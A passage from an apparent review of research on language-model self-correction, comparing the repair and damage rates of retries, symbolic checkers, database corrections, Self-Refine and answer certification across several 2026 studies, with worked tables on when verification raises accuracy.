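Even a perfect detector would not have helped much. Hegde estimates that if the same 540 retries had all gone to wrong answers, the gain would have been 66 questions out of 1,319, or five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained about as much. Both estimates assume that the other rates would stay the same, but a better detector would flag different errors, which might be easier or harder to repair.

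The number of answers flagged also matters. A detector that scores each trace can flag only the most suspicious ones, which raises its precision but misses more errors. Hegde estimated the effect for 1,500 training questions, using a repair rate of 16.1% and a damage rate of 76.5%.

| Share of answers flagged | Precision | Expected change in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.3% | +20 |
| 40% | 90.7% | +45 |
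| 70% | 82.1% | −5 |
| 100% | 71.2% | −159 |

The repair rate is low partly because a retry usually cannot build on correct steps. At most 16% of LLaMA's wrong traces had any correct equations before the first false one. In the rest, either the first equation was false or none were. A retry then means solving the whole problem again, which the model has just failed to do. The damage rate is high because the new answer replaces the old one even when the old one was right, and this model solves few problems on any attempt.

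### Local corrections and fresh attempts

Correcting false equations immediately worked much better for Elimelech and colleagues, whose SymPy checker raised overall accuracy by 1.4–5.6 points. With the checker running, the model correctly solved 21–51% of the problems for which its unaided answer was wrong and contained a violation that the checker detected. This somewhat overstates the repair rate, because the answers came from separate runs and some would have improved by chance.

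The gains are surprising given how imprecise the flags were. For Qwen3-30B, at most about half of the flagged answers were wrong. At Hegde's repair and damage rates, acting on 100 such flags would repair 6 answers and damage 37, but accuracy among the flagged answers rose by 10.2 points. When half the flagged answers are right, accuracy can rise only if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate, so the corrections must have damaged far fewer answers than LLaMA's retries did.

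Several differences could explain this:

- **Model.** Newer models are probably better than LLaMA-2-7B-chat at using a correction.
- **Task.** Symbolic mathematics consists more of equations than word problems do, so more of the errors are probably local slips.
- **Feedback.** The SymPy checker's correction concerns a single faulty line. LLaMA started again with worked examples chosen to suit a diagnosis of its error, and that diagnosis was right only 59% of the time.

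The two studies differ in all three respects at once, so they can't show how much each contributes.

When a system built by Polat and colleagues flagged a wrong chemical fact and supplied the correct value from a database, the model repaired 80–97% of the errors. They also tried flagging values that varied between repeated answers, without supplying the correct ones, and only 46% of the new answers were correct. A model can't recover a compound's properties by thinking again if it never learned them.

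The gain also depends on correcting something that affects the answer. In a separate test of 52 tasks, Polat and colleagues checked the chemical facts but not the calculations that used them. This did not improve the final answers, and rewriting flagged responses damaged 8% of those that had been right. When they added a check on the final calculated quantity, 90% of answers were right, compared with 83% without checks.

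More detailed feedback does not always help. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compared two ways to continue after a proof assistant rejects a proof. One gave the model its failed proof and the correct error message, and the other had it start afresh. A Qwen model solved 40 of 167 problems with the error message and 45 with a fresh start. DeepSeek-Prover solved 12 of 137 with the error message and 34 with a fresh start. The failed proof may draw the model back to an approach that doesn't work. An error message may be more useful when the mistake is a wrong sign than when the strategy is wrong.

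Damage rates also vary widely. The last column below shows the threshold formula applied to rates from three studies. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), Self-Refine has a model criticise and revise its own answer. The financial figures come from *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) and are based on counts of separate requirements that an answer must meet. "Gated" repair first decides whether a draft needs any change.

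| Action | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Share that must be wrong to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry flagged word problems (LLaMA) | 12.3% | 74.6% | 85.9% |
| Self-Refine, mathematics | 17.3% | 4.5% | 20.6% |
| General verification, finance | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45.3% |
| Gated repair, finance | 14.6% | 2.1% | 12.6% |

The first row covers only flagged answers, while the others cover all answers or requirements, including those the system left alone, which partly explains their lower damage rates. In the mathematics test, 58% of the first answers were wrong, far above the break-even share, and Self-Refine raised accuracy by 8.1 points. If only 10% had been wrong, the same rates would have lowered accuracy.

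### Withholding an answer

Instead of trying again, a system can decline to answer when a check fails. This never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but it discards right answers that fail the check. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, 88 solutions still failed the check after the system's last attempt, and 18 of them had the right answer.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either certifies an answer or declines to give one. The system rewrites a solution as a series of steps, each with a stated justification, and language models judge the steps. The judges had no computer algebra or other software, so the study provides a comparison for automatic checks but does not test them.

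On three runs of 100 graduate-level science questions, the system certified 105 of 300 answers, a coverage of 35%. Of these, 92 (87.6%) were right, compared with 56.3% of the model's first answers. The system therefore returned about 77 fewer right answers and 118 fewer wrong ones than if it had given every first answer. This is better overall if a wrong answer does more than about two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

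A much simpler method did almost as well. The researchers had the model answer each question eight times, which used about as many output tokens as certification, and accepted only answers with enough agreement. This method also accepted answers for 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. Certification's estimated advantage is 4.8 points (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5), so the data don't show which method is better. Certification also used far more input tokens, about 72,000 per question compared with about 6,400 for the eight answers.

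Unlike a vote, certification also produces an argument that someone can inspect. But outside auditors, which were also language models, accepted only 61.0–67.6% of the certified arguments. The auditor that reviewed all 105 rejected 25 arguments that had the right answer. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each argument and no person or proof assistant reviewed their verdicts.

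The system often declined an answer even though no judge had found an error in it. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems with a smaller set of models, 88 ran to completion. In 52 of these, the system failed to turn the solution into valid steps, so the solution never reached a judge. The remedy is to improve the translation into steps rather than the judge.
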